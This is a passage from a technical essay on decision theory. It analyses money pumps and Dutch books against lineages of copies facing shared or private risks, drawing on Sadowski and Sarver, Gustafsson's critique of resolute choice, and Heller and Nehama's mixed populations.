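| Act after heads | Lineage's mean payoff, wet year | Lineage's mean payoff, dry year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | ½ × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5 | ½ × 1 + 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
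| Switch to S | ½ × 2.5 + 0.5 = 1.75 | ½ × 2.5 + 2 = 3.25 | 2.385 |

The copy refuses to exchange A for S, even for free. A copy that reevaluated the choice would leave out r(s) and pay to switch.

It may seem strange that p(s) doesn't change when the signal carries news about the weather. The news enters through k(s), because a signal that is common in wet years and rare in dry ones gives an act more influence on the lineage's wet-year payoff. For a single copy, the value of an act is proportional to

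Σ p(s) k(s) x(s) / m(s)

where m(s) is the lineage's mean payoff in condition s. By Bayes' rule, p(s) k(s) is proportional to the probability of s given the signal. A copy can therefore update its beliefs in the ordinary way and then apply Grafen's weights. Hanany and Klibanoff had earlier built dynamically consistent models of ambiguity aversion, but in those the agent's updated beliefs typically depart from Bayes' rule and depend on its original plan. Sadowski and Sarver keep the beliefs standard and let the plan enter through the other copies' payoffs.

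In one of their examples, the balls in an urn are either all red or all yellow, with equal probability, and each copy bets on a colour. A winner leaves one offspring and a loser none. If the balls are red, one copy in five receives a signal that reveals it. The other copies receive a second signal, which every copy receives if the balls are yellow. This second signal looks uninformative but makes yellow slightly more likely, at odds of 5 to 4. If every copy that receives it bets on yellow, only a fifth of the lineage wins when the balls are red, and the growth factor is 0.447. The best plan has each of these copies bet on red with probability 3/8, which raises the growth factor to 0.559. The plan works only if some copies bet on red even though they think yellow is more likely.

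The advantage of keeping to the plan compounds, so after a typical hundred years a lineage that refuses the free swap would be about 110 times as large as one that accepts it.

But the theorem covers only a decision problem that recurs indefinitely and types that already exist. It identifies which response to an offer grows fastest when copies keep receiving that offer. If no ancestor received an offer between its toss and its act, selection could not have favoured ancestors that refused, and a disposition to judge afresh could have survived because it did no harm.

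### What plan-keeping saves

An agent that keeps its plan does at least as well as the sophisticated one in all three of the earlier pumps.

| Offers | Sophisticated agent | Agent that keeps its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Buy A for 0.1, then swap A for S for 0.4 after heads | Refuses A: 2.385 | Buys A and keeps it: 2.4 |
| Nine re-tosses at 0.1 each | Buys one: 2.4 | Buys none: 2.5 |
| Pay 0.1 now to prevent a free swap of A for S after heads | Pays: 2.4 | Refuses both offers: 2.5 |

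A re-toss is worthless to the plan-keeper because half the lineage will be doing A and half B whether or not anyone tosses again.

The earlier proof that an agent can't trade its way to a sure loss assumed that no news arrived between trades. A plan-keeper is protected even when news does arrive. It ranks the lineage's total position by the same function before and after the toss, so no trade it accepts can lower that ranking. This protection requires each copy to count all the others that will receive the same news and the same offer.

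Plan-keeping also removes the reason to pay to avoid information. In Elga and Gustafsson's pump, a sophisticated copy holds a bet on heads that yields 0.1 less than usual, and it pays not to learn whether its coin matches the weather. The bet is worth 2.4 to the lineage. A plan-keeper who learns that the coin matches swaps the bet for A, which wins in the same cases and yields 0.1 more. If the coin doesn't match, it keeps the bet. In a wet year, half the copies then get 4 and half get 0.9. In a dry year, half get 1 and half get 3.9. The lineage's mean payoff is 2.45 in both, so it gains 0.05 from the information.

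### The urn with a signal

Sadowski and Sarver use the Ellsberg urn to show how the right choice after a signal can depend on what other copies will receive. As before, all the copies' urns have the same contents: one black ball and two others, each red or yellow. This time, each copy learns before betting whether its own ball is yellow. A copy whose ball isn't yellow must choose between betting on black and betting on red.

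It should bet on red if copies with yellow balls win under the plan, and on black if they lose.

| The other two balls | Yellow wins, others bet on red | Yellow wins, others bet on black | Yellow loses, others bet on red | Yellow loses, others bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both red | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| One red, one yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both yellow | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
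| Growth factor | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.33 |

The first three rows give the share of the lineage that wins. Copies that bet on red win most often when few others have yellow balls. If yellow wins too, more wins in one group offset fewer in the other, so two thirds of the lineage wins whatever the urns contain. If yellow loses, nothing offsets a shortage of red wins, and the lineage dies out when the urns contain no red balls.

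A copy that evaluated its options afresh would make the same choice between black and red in both cases, because its own news and options are the same. It would therefore have to abandon one of the two plans. Sadowski and Sarver point out that no rule for updating beliefs avoids this, so anyone with the Ellsberg preferences who receives this signal must give up either fresh evaluation or dynamic consistency.

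### Other copies and other possibilities

When each copy in a lineage flips its own coin, a copy that gets heads has thousands of counterparts that got tails and are doing B. The weather will determine how many offspring they leave, so a copy that keeps to A because of them is making an ordinary forward-looking choice for the lineage. Philosophers often describe fresh evaluation as ignoring what might have been, but in this case the tails branch is actually happening.

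This is why the same behaviour can count either as a violation of fresh evaluation or as an instance of it. Under Sadowski and Sarver's definition it is a violation, because the copy's choice after heads depends on the plan for tails. But the copy could forget the plan and still choose correctly, as long as it knew that half the lineage was now doing B.

Suppose instead that every copy follows the same coin toss and it lands heads, so nobody does B. Keeping A gives a growth factor of 2 and switching to S gives 2.5, so the lineage should switch. The plan "heads: S, tails: B" was already better before the toss, at 2.236 against 2, so switching is not a change of mind. Sadowski and Sarver's formula for signals that all copies receive together takes the logarithm separately for each signal, so the plan for tails doesn't affect the best choice after heads. An agent can then use fresh evaluation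 and remain dynamically consistent.

Real copies also matter in the urn example. Sadowski and Sarver discuss an experiment in which Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) wanted to observe choices after the news "not yellow". To collect these efficiently, they redrew the ball until it wasn't yellow, so no subject ever learned that the ball was yellow. On the evolutionary model, this removes the reason to bet on red, because there are no copies with yellow balls to balance. Black is then better both before and after the news, whatever the plan was. The subjects tended to choose black, which fits the model but doesn't favour it over fresh evaluation, since both predict that choice.

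A better test has to let both kinds of news occur. Bleichrodt and colleagues (2020) did this with a bag of 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each group had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Subjects first chose a colour to bet on if their card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even, then learned which it was and bet again. The choices of 73.2% of subjects fit fresh evaluation, and those of 66.2% fit dynamic consistency.

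These figures give the theorem little support as a description of people. About half of the violations of dynamic consistency came from subjects who changed their bets to red after learning whether the card was odd or even. Sadowski and Sarver suspect that these subjects judged the two questions separately instead of using one bet to hedge the other. They also mention an experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023) that fits plan-keeping better, in which people who disliked ambiguity seemed to ignore ambiguous information unless it was useful. None of the subjects had copies, so the experiments could at most reveal a habit people formed in other circumstances.

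For a lone agent, a private coin and a shared coin are the same. If it wanted only its own long-run growth and knew it was alone, it would prefer "heads: S, tails: B" from the start and would have no trouble carrying it out. A lone agent that has kept a lineage's preferences does have trouble, because it values "heads: A, tails: B" at 2.5 although nobody else is tossing a coin. After heads, no one is doing B, which is only what the agent would have done after tails, so it needs resoluteness in the full sense to keep to A.

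### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments. The table shows how each version applies to a lone agent that holds A after heads and would prefer S if it had no plan.

| Version | Why the agent keeps A | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan although it prefers S | Choosing against your own overall preference is irrational |
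| Revision | Adopting the plan made it prefer A | If it has to change its preferences to escape, the old ones were at fault |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan left it unable to take S | People can still depart from plans they have adopted |
| Second-order | It prefers S but also prefers to be steadfast | A preference for steadfastness belongs among its ordinary preferences |
| Fine-grained | It prefers "A, as planned" to "S, against the plan" | Having made a plan is no reason in itself to follow it |
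| Conservative | It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to depart from it | It does prefer to depart from it |

The philosopher David Gauthier defends the first version on the grounds that, judged before the toss, an agent that keeps A does better (2.5) than one that never adopted the plan (2.385). Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan. But after heads, the agent is choosing between keeping A and taking S, and it now prefers S, so the comparison with never having made a plan no longer helps it decide.

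Part of his objection to revision and constraint is that changing your preferences or binding yourself at the start is an extra option, which the original decision didn't include. For Odysseus, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast was a different option from sailing past untied. If a trader makes the extra option expensive enough, the agent won't take it and faces the original pump again.

The fine-grained version is close to Machina's view. Gustafsson objects that it makes the agent care about a sunk cost. The agent can no longer get whatever it hoped to gain from the plan on tails, so he sees no reason for it to turn down something better.

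One defence of plan-keeping treats a married couple, Alice and Bob, as a single agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob cares more, so with only these options they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California. He would like California much better than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because moving to California would already favour Bob so much. This violates Independence, since adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference for Boston over Atlanta.

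Bob doesn't get the job, and a trader offers to let the couple move to Boston for a penny. They refuse because they still regard Atlanta as fair, given how well Bob would have done in California. The defence also applies to a couple that had made no plan. If the job offer fell through unexpectedly, they could ask what they would have agreed on in advance and do that.

Critics of the example reply that once Bob has made a promise, the choice is between Atlanta and "Boston with Alice upset", so the couple's preferences may not violate Independence. They add that both would be better off if Bob could have Boston and compensate Alice. The defence of the example relies on the assumption that compensation isn't practical for such a large decision. Another criticism is that a couple's way of settling disagreements is a decision procedure and shouldn't count as a preference.

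Whatever we think of these replies, the couple's position differs from a lineage's. Bob suffers a real disappointment in Atlanta in return for a chance he no longer has, and there is no other Bob in California whose happiness makes up for it. The couple must let an unrealised possibility affect their choice, which Gustafsson thinks is a mistake.

Most of his objections don't apply to a copy whose lineage still has members doing B. The copy wants its lineage to grow, and keeping A makes the lineage grow faster, so keeping A doesn't go against its preference. It uses the same criterion before and after the toss, so it has no preferences to revise. It could take S, and it has no special wish to be steadfast. The copies that got tails haven't reproduced yet and the weather is still unknown, so what it expects from them isn't a sunk cost.

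When half the copies do A and half do B, a single copy is indifferent, under Grafen's weights, between keeping A and swapping it for S at no charge. In discussing the conservative version, Gustafsson argues that departing from a plan needn't be irrational if the agent doesn't prefer the plan. He may be right about each copy taken alone, but if every copy with heads departs, the lineage's growth falls from 2.5 to 2.385. To avoid that loss, its members must either break the tie in favour of the plan or judge the swap as a policy for everyone who got heads. Selection could favour either habit without making the alternative irrational for any individual.

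The objections still apply to the lone agent, but they concern its rationality, not its losses. An agent that keeps A pays the trader nothing, even if keeping A is irrational. Gustafsson makes a similar point about agents that revise their preferences to escape a pump. He accepts that they escape it, and he takes this to support the argument against their original preferences.

### When there is no plan to keep

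A copy in a lineage can handle an offer that its plan doesn't cover, because the conditional formula uses only the new act and what the other copies are doing. Suppose the trader improves S so that it yields 2.6 instead of 2.5 and offers it to every copy holding A. The growth factor stays at 2.5 if they all refuse and falls to 2.437 if they all accept. The best response is for each to accept with a probability of about 22%, which raises the growth factor slightly, to 2.506, a gain that a fixed rule of refusing every swap would miss.

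Like the couple, a lone agent has to ask what it would have planned. McClennen accepts that this can matter even if the agent never made a plan. But the agent keeps A if it imagines planning before the toss, and takes S if it imagines planning just afterwards. Without an actual plan, it needs some other reason to prefer the earlier moment.

Preparation can also change how an agent ranks its fallback options. Sadowski and Sarver consider a copy that must prepare in one of two ways before its signal arrives. The first way turns x units of food into x offspring, and the second turns them into √x. The copy's best act brings 4 units for certain, so it prepares in the first way. Its two fallbacks are 1/25 of a unit for certain, or an even chance of 1/9 of a unit or nothing. The second preparation is best for both fallbacks, and under it the certain one is better, with 1/5 expected offspring against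 1/6. But once the copy has prepared in the first way, the risky fallback is better, with 1/18 against 1/25. The copy still carries out its best plan, but if that plan becomes impossible, its choice may not follow its earlier ranking of the fallbacks.

A lone agent must remember the plan or be able to reconstruct it, whereas a copy in a lineage can forget the plan but must know what the other copies are doing. That may be just as hard for an animal, or for a running instance of an AI system that can't see the other instances. If a copy that holds A wrongly assumes that all the others do too, the original pump will work on it. Selection can reduce the need for memory by building in a fixed response, such as never trading after a toss, but only for offers that recur often enough to matter.

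Keeping the plan can also become a mistake if the other copies disappear. Suppose some of the copies with tails die before they reproduce, and let t be the share of the surviving lineage that does B. If every copy with heads must make the same choice, the growth factors are

keep A: √(4 + 9t − 9t²)

switch to S: √(6.25 − 2.25t²)

The two are equal at t = ⅓, where both give about 2.45. The lineage began with equal numbers of heads and tails, so the copies with heads should switch together once more than half of those with tails have died. If each can toss another coin, some of them should switch sooner. At t = ⅓, for example, the lineage returns to 2.5 if half the copies with heads take S and the rest keep A.

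With no copies left on tails, a lineage that keeps A has a growth factor of 2, a fifth less than the 2.5 it could have had, because it is following a plan whose second half no longer exists. This isn't a sure loss, though, because in a wet year A still yields 4 offspring, while S would have yielded 2.5.

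## Dutch books against bets judged separately and against many copies

All the pumps so far depend on news, such as the result of a coin toss, that changes how the agent ranks its options. A trader can exploit the agent without news if the agent judges each offer in isolation, or if its copies disagree about what the lineage holds.

### Two tickets that cover every kind of year

Suppose an agent has 1 unit of payoff for sure, a ticket that pays 3 if the year is wet, and another that pays 3 if it is dry. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent will have 4 either way. Every copy in the lineage is in the same position, so the growth criterion values these holdings at 4.

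An agent that judges each ticket alone considers only the sure 1 and that ticket, and forgets the other one. It pictures having 4 in one kind of year and 1 in the other, for a growth factor of 2. Without the ticket it would have 1, so the ticket seems to be worth 1. A trader now makes three offers:

1. The trader buys the wet ticket for 1.1.
2. The trader buys the dry ticket for 1.1.
3. The trader sells the agent a sure payment of 3 for 2.9.

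The agent accepts all three trades and ends with 1 + 1.1 + 1.1 − 2.9 + 3 = 3.3 instead of 4. The third trade helps the agent, since without it the agent would have only 3.2. But it makes the mistake easy to see, because the agent pays 2.9 for the equivalent of what it just sold for 2.2.

An agent that judges its whole position starts from 4. If it sells the wet ticket for x, it will have 1 + x in a wet year and 4 + x in a dry one. It breaks even when √((1 + x)(4 + x)) = 4, so its minimum price is about 1.77. After selling at that price, it would have 2.77 in a wet year and 5.77 in a dry one, and would need about 1.23 for the dry ticket to get back to 4. The two prices add up to exactly 3. The agent requires more for the first ticket because selling it creates exposure to the weather, which selling the second removes. It refuses the trader's first offer of 1.1 because accepting would lower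 its growth factor to 3.27.

An agent that remembers both tickets can still be exploited if it misjudges how they are related. Mu Zhang's *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) distinguishes narrow bracketing, judging each risk in isolation, from correlation neglect, treating related risks as independent. An agent that neglected the correlation would think its two tickets left it with 7, 4, 4 or 1, each with probability ¼. It would value this position at about 3.25 and sell the pair for 2.3.

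People make similar mistakes. Zhang cites Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) as finding that narrow bracketing can lead to stochastically dominated choices. In Ellis and Freeman (2020), most subjects' choices fit either fully narrow or fully broad bracketing, and only about 5% of subjects fell in between.

### The package principle

The package principle holds that bets an agent finds acceptable singly are also acceptable together. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) expresses it through prices. If an agent believes proposition i to degree cᵢ and a bet on it pays Sᵢ, the agent should pay

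S₁c₁ + S₂c₂ + … + Sₙcₙ

for the whole set of bets, which is the sum of their separate prices.

Dutch book arguments need this principle to defend the additivity axiom of probability. Under that axiom, if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to profit from an agent that prices a ticket on "one or the other" above the total price of the separate tickets. The trader buys the separate tickets from the agent and sells it the combined one. In the three offers above, the agent makes these trades, selling each separate ticket for about 0.37 per unit of payoff and buying the combined one for 0.97.

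Each trade is acceptable by itself, but concluding that the agent should accept all three requires the package principle. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* points out that an agent that cares about the net outcome of all its transactions may have no reason to accept all three. Its example is someone who has bet heavily that she will buy no more bets today and may therefore refuse any further bet, however good. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* traces the objection to Henry Kyburg (1978) and Frederic Schick (1986).

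The principle can fail for anyone, not just bet-hedgers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. She might accept either of two $2 bets for a chance to win enough for a newspaper, but not both, because if she lost both she would have to walk home.

The agent that sold its tickets too cheaply has ordinary beliefs about the weather, with probability ½ for wet and ½ for dry. According to the converse Dutch book theorem, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, no finite set of bets at prices that match such beliefs can guarantee a loss. The trader wins because the agent's prices don't match its beliefs. So this Dutch book reveals a fault in how the agent values combinations of bets, not in its probabilities.

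One reply to the objection is that the agent's conflicting prices are themselves the fault. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in the 1920s, wrote that such a person's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Brad Armendt calls valuing the same option in two ways "divided-mind" inconsistency. The agent that judges tickets separately is inconsistent in this way, since it values a certain 3 differently when it comes as two tickets. The agent that judges its whole position always asks 3 for the pair. It asks 1.77 or 1.23 for the same ticket, depending on what else it holds, but those sales would leave it in different positions.

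Another reply is to make the bets pay in utility instead of money. For a bet-hedger, such a bet would multiply everything the lineage holds by u in a wet year and by v in a dry one. This changes V by ½ ln u + ½ ln v whatever the lineage already has, so two bets that are acceptable separately are also acceptable together, and the agent could safely judge them one at a time. But a ticket that pays a fixed amount doesn't work this way, because 3 extra units matter more to a lineage that has 1 than to one that has 4.

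### Prices for small bets

Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, assume that the price of several bets together is the sum of their separate prices, but only for bets too small to affect the value of other bets. They use this assumption to answer the economist Menahem Yaari, who argued in 1985 that an agent must be risk-neutral to avoid Dutch books. In their view, the agent only has to look risk-neutral when the stakes are small, and it can still dislike large risks.

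The price of a small ticket depends on both the probability that it pays and how much the agent would value an extra unit if it did. Under the growth criterion, the price per unit of a ticket that pays in condition s is

[p(s)/m(s)] ÷ [sum of p/m over all conditions]

where m(s) is what the lineage holds in that condition. These are Grafen's weights, scaled to add up to 1.

A lineage with 4 in both kinds of year prices either ticket at approximately 0.5 per unit. This approximation is very good for a ticket that pays only 0.1, where the exact asking price is about 0.503 per unit. For a ticket that pays 3, the exact asking price is 0.59 per unit.

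A lineage that holds (4, 1) has 4 units in a wet year and 1 in a dry one. An extra unit is worth four times as much to it in a dry year, so it prices a small wet ticket at 0.2 and a small dry one at 0.8. A lineage that holds (1, 4) prices them at 0.8 and 0.2. Each pair of prices adds up to 1, so a trader can't make a Dutch book from small bets against copies that all use the same pair.

### A middleman between copies

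Suppose half the copies in a lineage do A and half do B, so the lineage actually holds 2.5 in both wet and dry years. Each copy knows only its own act and assumes that all the others do the same act. The copies that do A therefore believe the lineage holds (4, 1), and the copies that do B believe it holds (1, 4). All of them agree that wet and dry years are equally likely.

A middleman buys small wet tickets from the copies with A at 0.2 and sells them to the copies with B at 0.8. Because it resells every ticket it buys, it gains 0.6 per unit whatever the weather, minus the small amount it must leave each side to make the trade attractive.

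In *Rate of Arbitrage and Reconciled Beliefs*, Feinberg and Scarsini (2003) give a formula for the profit available from risk-neutral agents with different beliefs. The most a trader can guarantee per dollar of payout is the sum of the highest prices any agent will pay for a $1 ticket on each state, minus 1. In their example, Alice thinks the chances of two states are 1/3 and 2/3, while Bob thinks they are 1/2 and 1/2. Carol sells Alice a $1 ticket on the second state for $2/3 and sells Bob one on the first state for $1/2. She collects $7/6 and must pay out exactly $1. For the copies, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

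The gap narrows as the copies trade, because a copy that sells wet tickets comes to have less in wet years and more in dry ones. The total that the middleman can take is therefore limited:

| | Before trading | Trade | After trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with A | 4 wet, 1 dry | Sells tickets that pay 3 if wet, for 1 in total | 2 wet, 2 dry |
| Copy with B | 1 wet, 4 dry | Buys the same tickets for 2 in total | 2 wet, 2 dry |
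| Middleman | 0 | Collects 2 and pays 1 | 1 wet, 1 dry |

The middleman takes 1 from each pair of copies, or 0.5 per copy, which lowers the lineage's growth factor from 2.5 to 2. This loss cancels the lineage's entire gain from tossing private coins instead of a shared one.

No copy thinks it has lost anything, because each valued its original act at 2. A copy with A gives up 2 units in a wet year and gains 1 in a dry year, so it sees the trade as insurance. But the lineage as a whole was not exposed to the weather, so it had nothing to insure against, and it is worse off in both wet and dry years.

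### A middleman in a mixed population

In the mixed population that Heller and Nehama propose, the middleman can profit even if every member knows all the facts, because members differ in how much they dislike correlated risk. Consider a gamble that pays everyone who holds it 1 in a bad year and 9 in a good year, where the two kinds of year are equally likely. The most cautious member values it at its harmonic mean, 1/(½ × 1 + ½ × 1/9) = 1.8. The boldest member values it at its ordinary average, 5.

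A middleman buys the gamble from the most cautious member for 1.8 units and sells it to the boldest for 5. Together, the two members started with the gamble and 5 units and end with the gamble and 1.8 units. They lose 3.2 units whatever the weather, even though each made a trade that was acceptable by its own standards.

The middleman can profit without knowing which members are bold. In the evenly spread population, a quarter of the members value the gamble below 2.25 and a quarter value it above 4. Suppose half the members have the gamble and half have 4 units each, with the same range of attitudes in both halves. The middleman offers to buy gambles for 2.25 and sell them for 4. An eighth of the members sell and an eighth buy, so the middleman makes 1.75 on each gamble, or about 0.22 per member. The lineage's growth factor falls from 4.03 to 3.79.

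In the exactly optimal version of the mixed population, intermediate members can violate Independence. Heller and Nehama give an example where the median member prefers a sure 3 to a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability ¾ and 20 with probability ¼. Mixing each option half and half with a gamble that pays 10 or 15 reverses this preference. No member of the evenly spread population violates Independence, which removes one way to exploit individuals.

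Heller and Nehama note that a lineage could get the same shares of bold and cautious choices if each copy drew a new attitude to risk for every decision. This would make a single copy exploitable. A copy with 4 units might draw a bold attitude and buy the gamble for 4, then draw a cautious one and sell it back for 2.25, losing 1.75 whatever the weather. The trader could repeat each offer until the copy drew a suitable attitude. The copy could prevent this by drawing one attitude and keeping it until the year was over.

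Whether the group's loss counts as exploitation depends on whether its members share an interest. Alice and Bob jointly lose money to Carol, but if they are strangers, neither has an obvious reason to care about the other's losses. The copies' losses, however, all reduce the growth of one lineage, so selection favours a policy that prevents such losses if middlemen are common enough to matter. Nau and McCardle similarly expect traders who seek sure profits to create pressure for coherent behaviour in markets.

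### Shared records

The copies that do A and those that do B disagree about a matter of fact, so a shared record of what the lineage holds would resolve their disagreement. Every copy would see that the lineage has 2.5 in both kinds of year and would price both tickets at 0.5, so the middleman could not profit.

Feinberg and Scarsini propose a compromise for agents who have no such fact to consult. It divides the highest price for each state by the sum of those highest prices. Alice and Bob would both adopt probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7 for the two states, and the copies would all adopt prices of 0.5 and 0.5.

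If all the copies used the same pair of prices, any pair that adds up to 1 would stop the middleman, but the pair they used might not be the best for growth. Suppose three quarters of the copies do A. The lineage then has 3.25 in a wet year and 1.75 in a dry one, so a small wet ticket is worth 0.35 to it. The compromise would still be 0.5, because it depends on which prices the copies have and not on how many copies have each. An outsider could then sell the lineage wet tickets for 0.45, and the lineage would overpay, though it wouldn't suffer a sure loss.

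Copies without reliable records could protect themselves by quoting a lower price for buying than for selling. Nau and McCardle show that a middleman can't make a sure profit as long as some set of prices falls within every agent's range. For example, the copies with A might buy wet tickets at up to 0.2 and sell them for at least 0.6, while the copies with B buy at up to 0.4 and sell for at least 0.8. The middleman would then have to buy at 0.6 and resell at 0.4. But the copies would miss some good trades, such as an outsider's offer to buy wet tickets at 0.55.

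Shared records also have to include offers that other copies are about to accept. Suppose the record correctly shows that the lineage has 2.5 in both wet and dry years, and a trader offers every copy a ticket for 1.4 that pays 3 in a wet year. Each copy assumes its own purchase is too small to affect the lineage, so it values the ticket at 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and buys it. Once every copy has bought one, the lineage has 4.1 in a wet year and 1.1 in a dry one.

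The copies now see from the updated record that a small wet ticket is worth only about 0.21 per unit, or 0.63 for a payoff of 3. The trader offers 0.65, and every copy sells. In both kinds of year, the lineage ends with 1.75 and each copy has lost 0.75. The record was accurate before each round of offers, but no copy allowed for the others' answers. If they had judged the first offer as one made to the whole lineage, they would have seen that accepting it together would reduce the growth factor from 2.5 to 2.12.

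In the mixed population, a record alone doesn't help, because the members disagree about risk, not about the facts. They also need a common rule for outside offers, such as applying the growth criterion to the recorded totals. In the example where half the members have the gamble and half have 4 units, every member would then price the gamble at about 3.22. But if members could do this, the lineage would have less need for a mixture of attitudes. Heller and Nehama think it implausible that, for most of our evolutionary past, individuals knew what the whole population was doing.

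### Internal trade

Copies can also remove the middleman's opportunity by trading with each other first. A copy with A promises 1.5 units to a copy with B if the year is wet, and the copy with B promises 1.5 in return if it is dry. Both then have 2.5 in either kind of year. Each prefers this to its original act, which it valued at 2, and the lineage's total is unchanged.

Nau and McCardle describe how such trade moves payoffs in each condition from agents who price them low to agents who price them high, until the agents' prices agree. If all the copies have logarithmic utility, the price they reach is also the best one for growth. For example, if three quarters of the copies do A, the copies stop trading when a wet ticket costs 0.35. They can reach this price without knowing how many others do A.

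In the mixed population, the most cautious member could sell its gamble directly to the boldest for, say, 3 units. The payment would stay in the lineage, and a middleman could no longer profit by buying the gamble from one and selling it to the other for more. But members with different attitudes to risk may settle on a price that isn't best for growth, so an outsider could still offer them a bad bargain.

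Internal trade also protects the copies that do A and B from the offer made to all of them at once. After the exchange, each copy has 2.5 in both kinds of year, just as the lineage does on average. A copy that judges the wet ticket at 1.4 by its own holdings will refuse it, because buying would leave it with 4.1 or 1.1, a growth factor of 2.12 instead of 2.5. It doesn't need to know that the other copies have received the same offer. This protection requires that copies can transfer payoffs and will keep their promises once they know the weather. Seeds in the ground can't trade this way, but software agents with a common account might be able to.

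## Overpaying for safety, false claims about correlation, and the size of losses

A lineage that avoids every pump described so far can still lose to a trader if its copies are wrong about which risks they share.

### Selling a private gamble too cheaply

Suppose a lineage's ancestors faced only shared risks, and its copies treat every risk as shared. Each copy now has a private gamble that yields 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability. A copy will trade the private gamble for a guaranteed 3.1 offspring, because a shared gamble with the same odds would be worth only 3. But the private gamble is worth 5 to the lineage, so the buyer gains 1.9 offspring on average.

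The copy isn't sure to lose, because half the time the gamble would have paid only 1. Its preferences are also consistent. It would never buy the gamble back for more than 3, so the trader can't profit by repeatedly buying the gamble and selling it back. The copy has overpaid for safety, as a merchant might for insurance.

For the lineage, though, this is almost a sure loss. If a thousand copies sell at 3.1, the gambles they gave up will almost certainly average between 4.6 and 5.4. If the lineage repeated the mistake every year for ten years, it would be less than 1% of the size it would have reached by keeping the gambles.

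Every agent is neutral towards private risk in the populations that Heller and Nehama find grow fastest, so this mistake is a sign that the environment has changed. Robson and Robalino argue that individuals can adjust their attitudes to risk if they can observe their conditions, but that evolution can't program a response to conditions that are too new. A lone copy can't observe correlation.

Such a lineage might accept even less than 3. *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds* (Robson and Samuelson, 2022) shows that selection can produce arbitrarily strong aversion to shared risk if individuals need some minimum of resources to reproduce. For example, suppose the gamble pays in food, and a copy needs one unit to stay alive and has one offspring for each further unit. A shared gamble on 1 or 9 would then wipe out the lineage in its first bad year, so a copy that believed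 the gamble was shared would sell it for anything above 1.

The opposite mistake, treating a shared gamble as private, is just as harmful. A copy that makes this mistake will give up a sure 4.9 for a shared gamble on 1 or 9, and if every copy does so, the lineage's growth factor falls from 4.9 to 3.

Humans may carry some of this caution into modern markets. People invest far less in stocks than their aversion to other risks would predict, and Robson and Orr (2021), in *Evolved attitudes to risk and the demand for equity*, suggest that an evolved dislike of shared risk helps explain why. Stock market risk is shared, so these investors haven't misjudged the correlation. If Robson and Orr are right, investors are applying an attitude that suited their ancestors' reproduction to their own savings, which may cost them a lot of money.

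### Lying about correlation

A trader can also create the mistake. Suppose a lineage can do only A or B, and all its copies follow one shared coin, so its growth factor is 2. A seller offers each copy a private coin for 0.4. The copies would pay up to 0.5, because private coins would raise the growth factor to 2.5 before the fee. But the seller's coins all secretly follow the same signal. After the fee, either every copy gets 3.6 or every copy gets 0.6, and the growth factor drops to 1.47.

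Every copy is 0.4 worse off in every case than it would have been with the coin it already had. That is a sure loss, but it isn't a money pump by the standard of *Money-Pump Arguments*, because the copies didn't know what they were buying.

The fraud also does not depend on violating Independence. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of the lineage's yearly multiplier would compare ln 2.1 with ln 2 and buy the coin too. Both agents can be defrauded because they value lower correlation. A copy that cared only about its own average number of offspring would give up nothing for a private coin, since it expects 2.5 offspring either way.

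A trader can profit by telling the truth as well as by lying. If a copy wrongly believes that its gamble on 1 or 9 is shared, a trader can buy the gamble for 3.1, prove that it was private, and sell it back for 4. The copy ends up with the same gamble and 0.9 less. It had a good reason to change its valuation, but only the trader knew that the change was coming.

Copies can protect themselves by withholding payment until they have compared their coin flips. If ten copies have truly private coins, the chance that all ten land the same way is 1 in 512, whereas with a shared coin it happens every time. A seller might still pass a short test by linking the coins only in some years.

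### How other income limits the losses

In the examples so far, everything a copy has depends on the act it chooses. Suppose instead that each copy also receives N units from other sources, whatever the weather. Let M be the lineage's average total payoff, and suppose a wet or dry year moves the total up or down by d. The growth factor is then

√((M + d)(M − d)) = √(M² − d²) ≈ M − d²/(2M)

The lineage will therefore give up as much as about d²/(2M) to remove the risk. In the two-trade pump, the original plan ("heads: S, tails: B") has d = 0.75, so the first trade is worth about 0.28/M. After heads, a copy that judges afresh compares S with A alone. For that comparison d = 1.5, so the copy will give up as much as about 1.1/M. Since M is N + 2.5, these limits are close to 0.28/N and 1.1/N when N is large.

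Each limit in the table is calculated separately, without subtracting any other fee. The last column is the difference between 5 and the lowest price at which a copy would sell the private gamble if it believed the risk was shared.

| Other income N | Most a copy pays to replace S with A before the toss | Most it pays to replace A with S after heads, or for a private coin | Gap on a private gamble of 1 or 9 |
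|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.115 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 0.00028 | 0.0011 | 0.0080 |

The loss shrinks even faster as a share of everything the lineage has, roughly as 1/N². At N = 10, the two-trade pump can take about 0.5% a year, which would leave the lineage 42% smaller after a century. At N = 100, it can take about 0.008% a year, which would leave the lineage less than 1% smaller over the same period.

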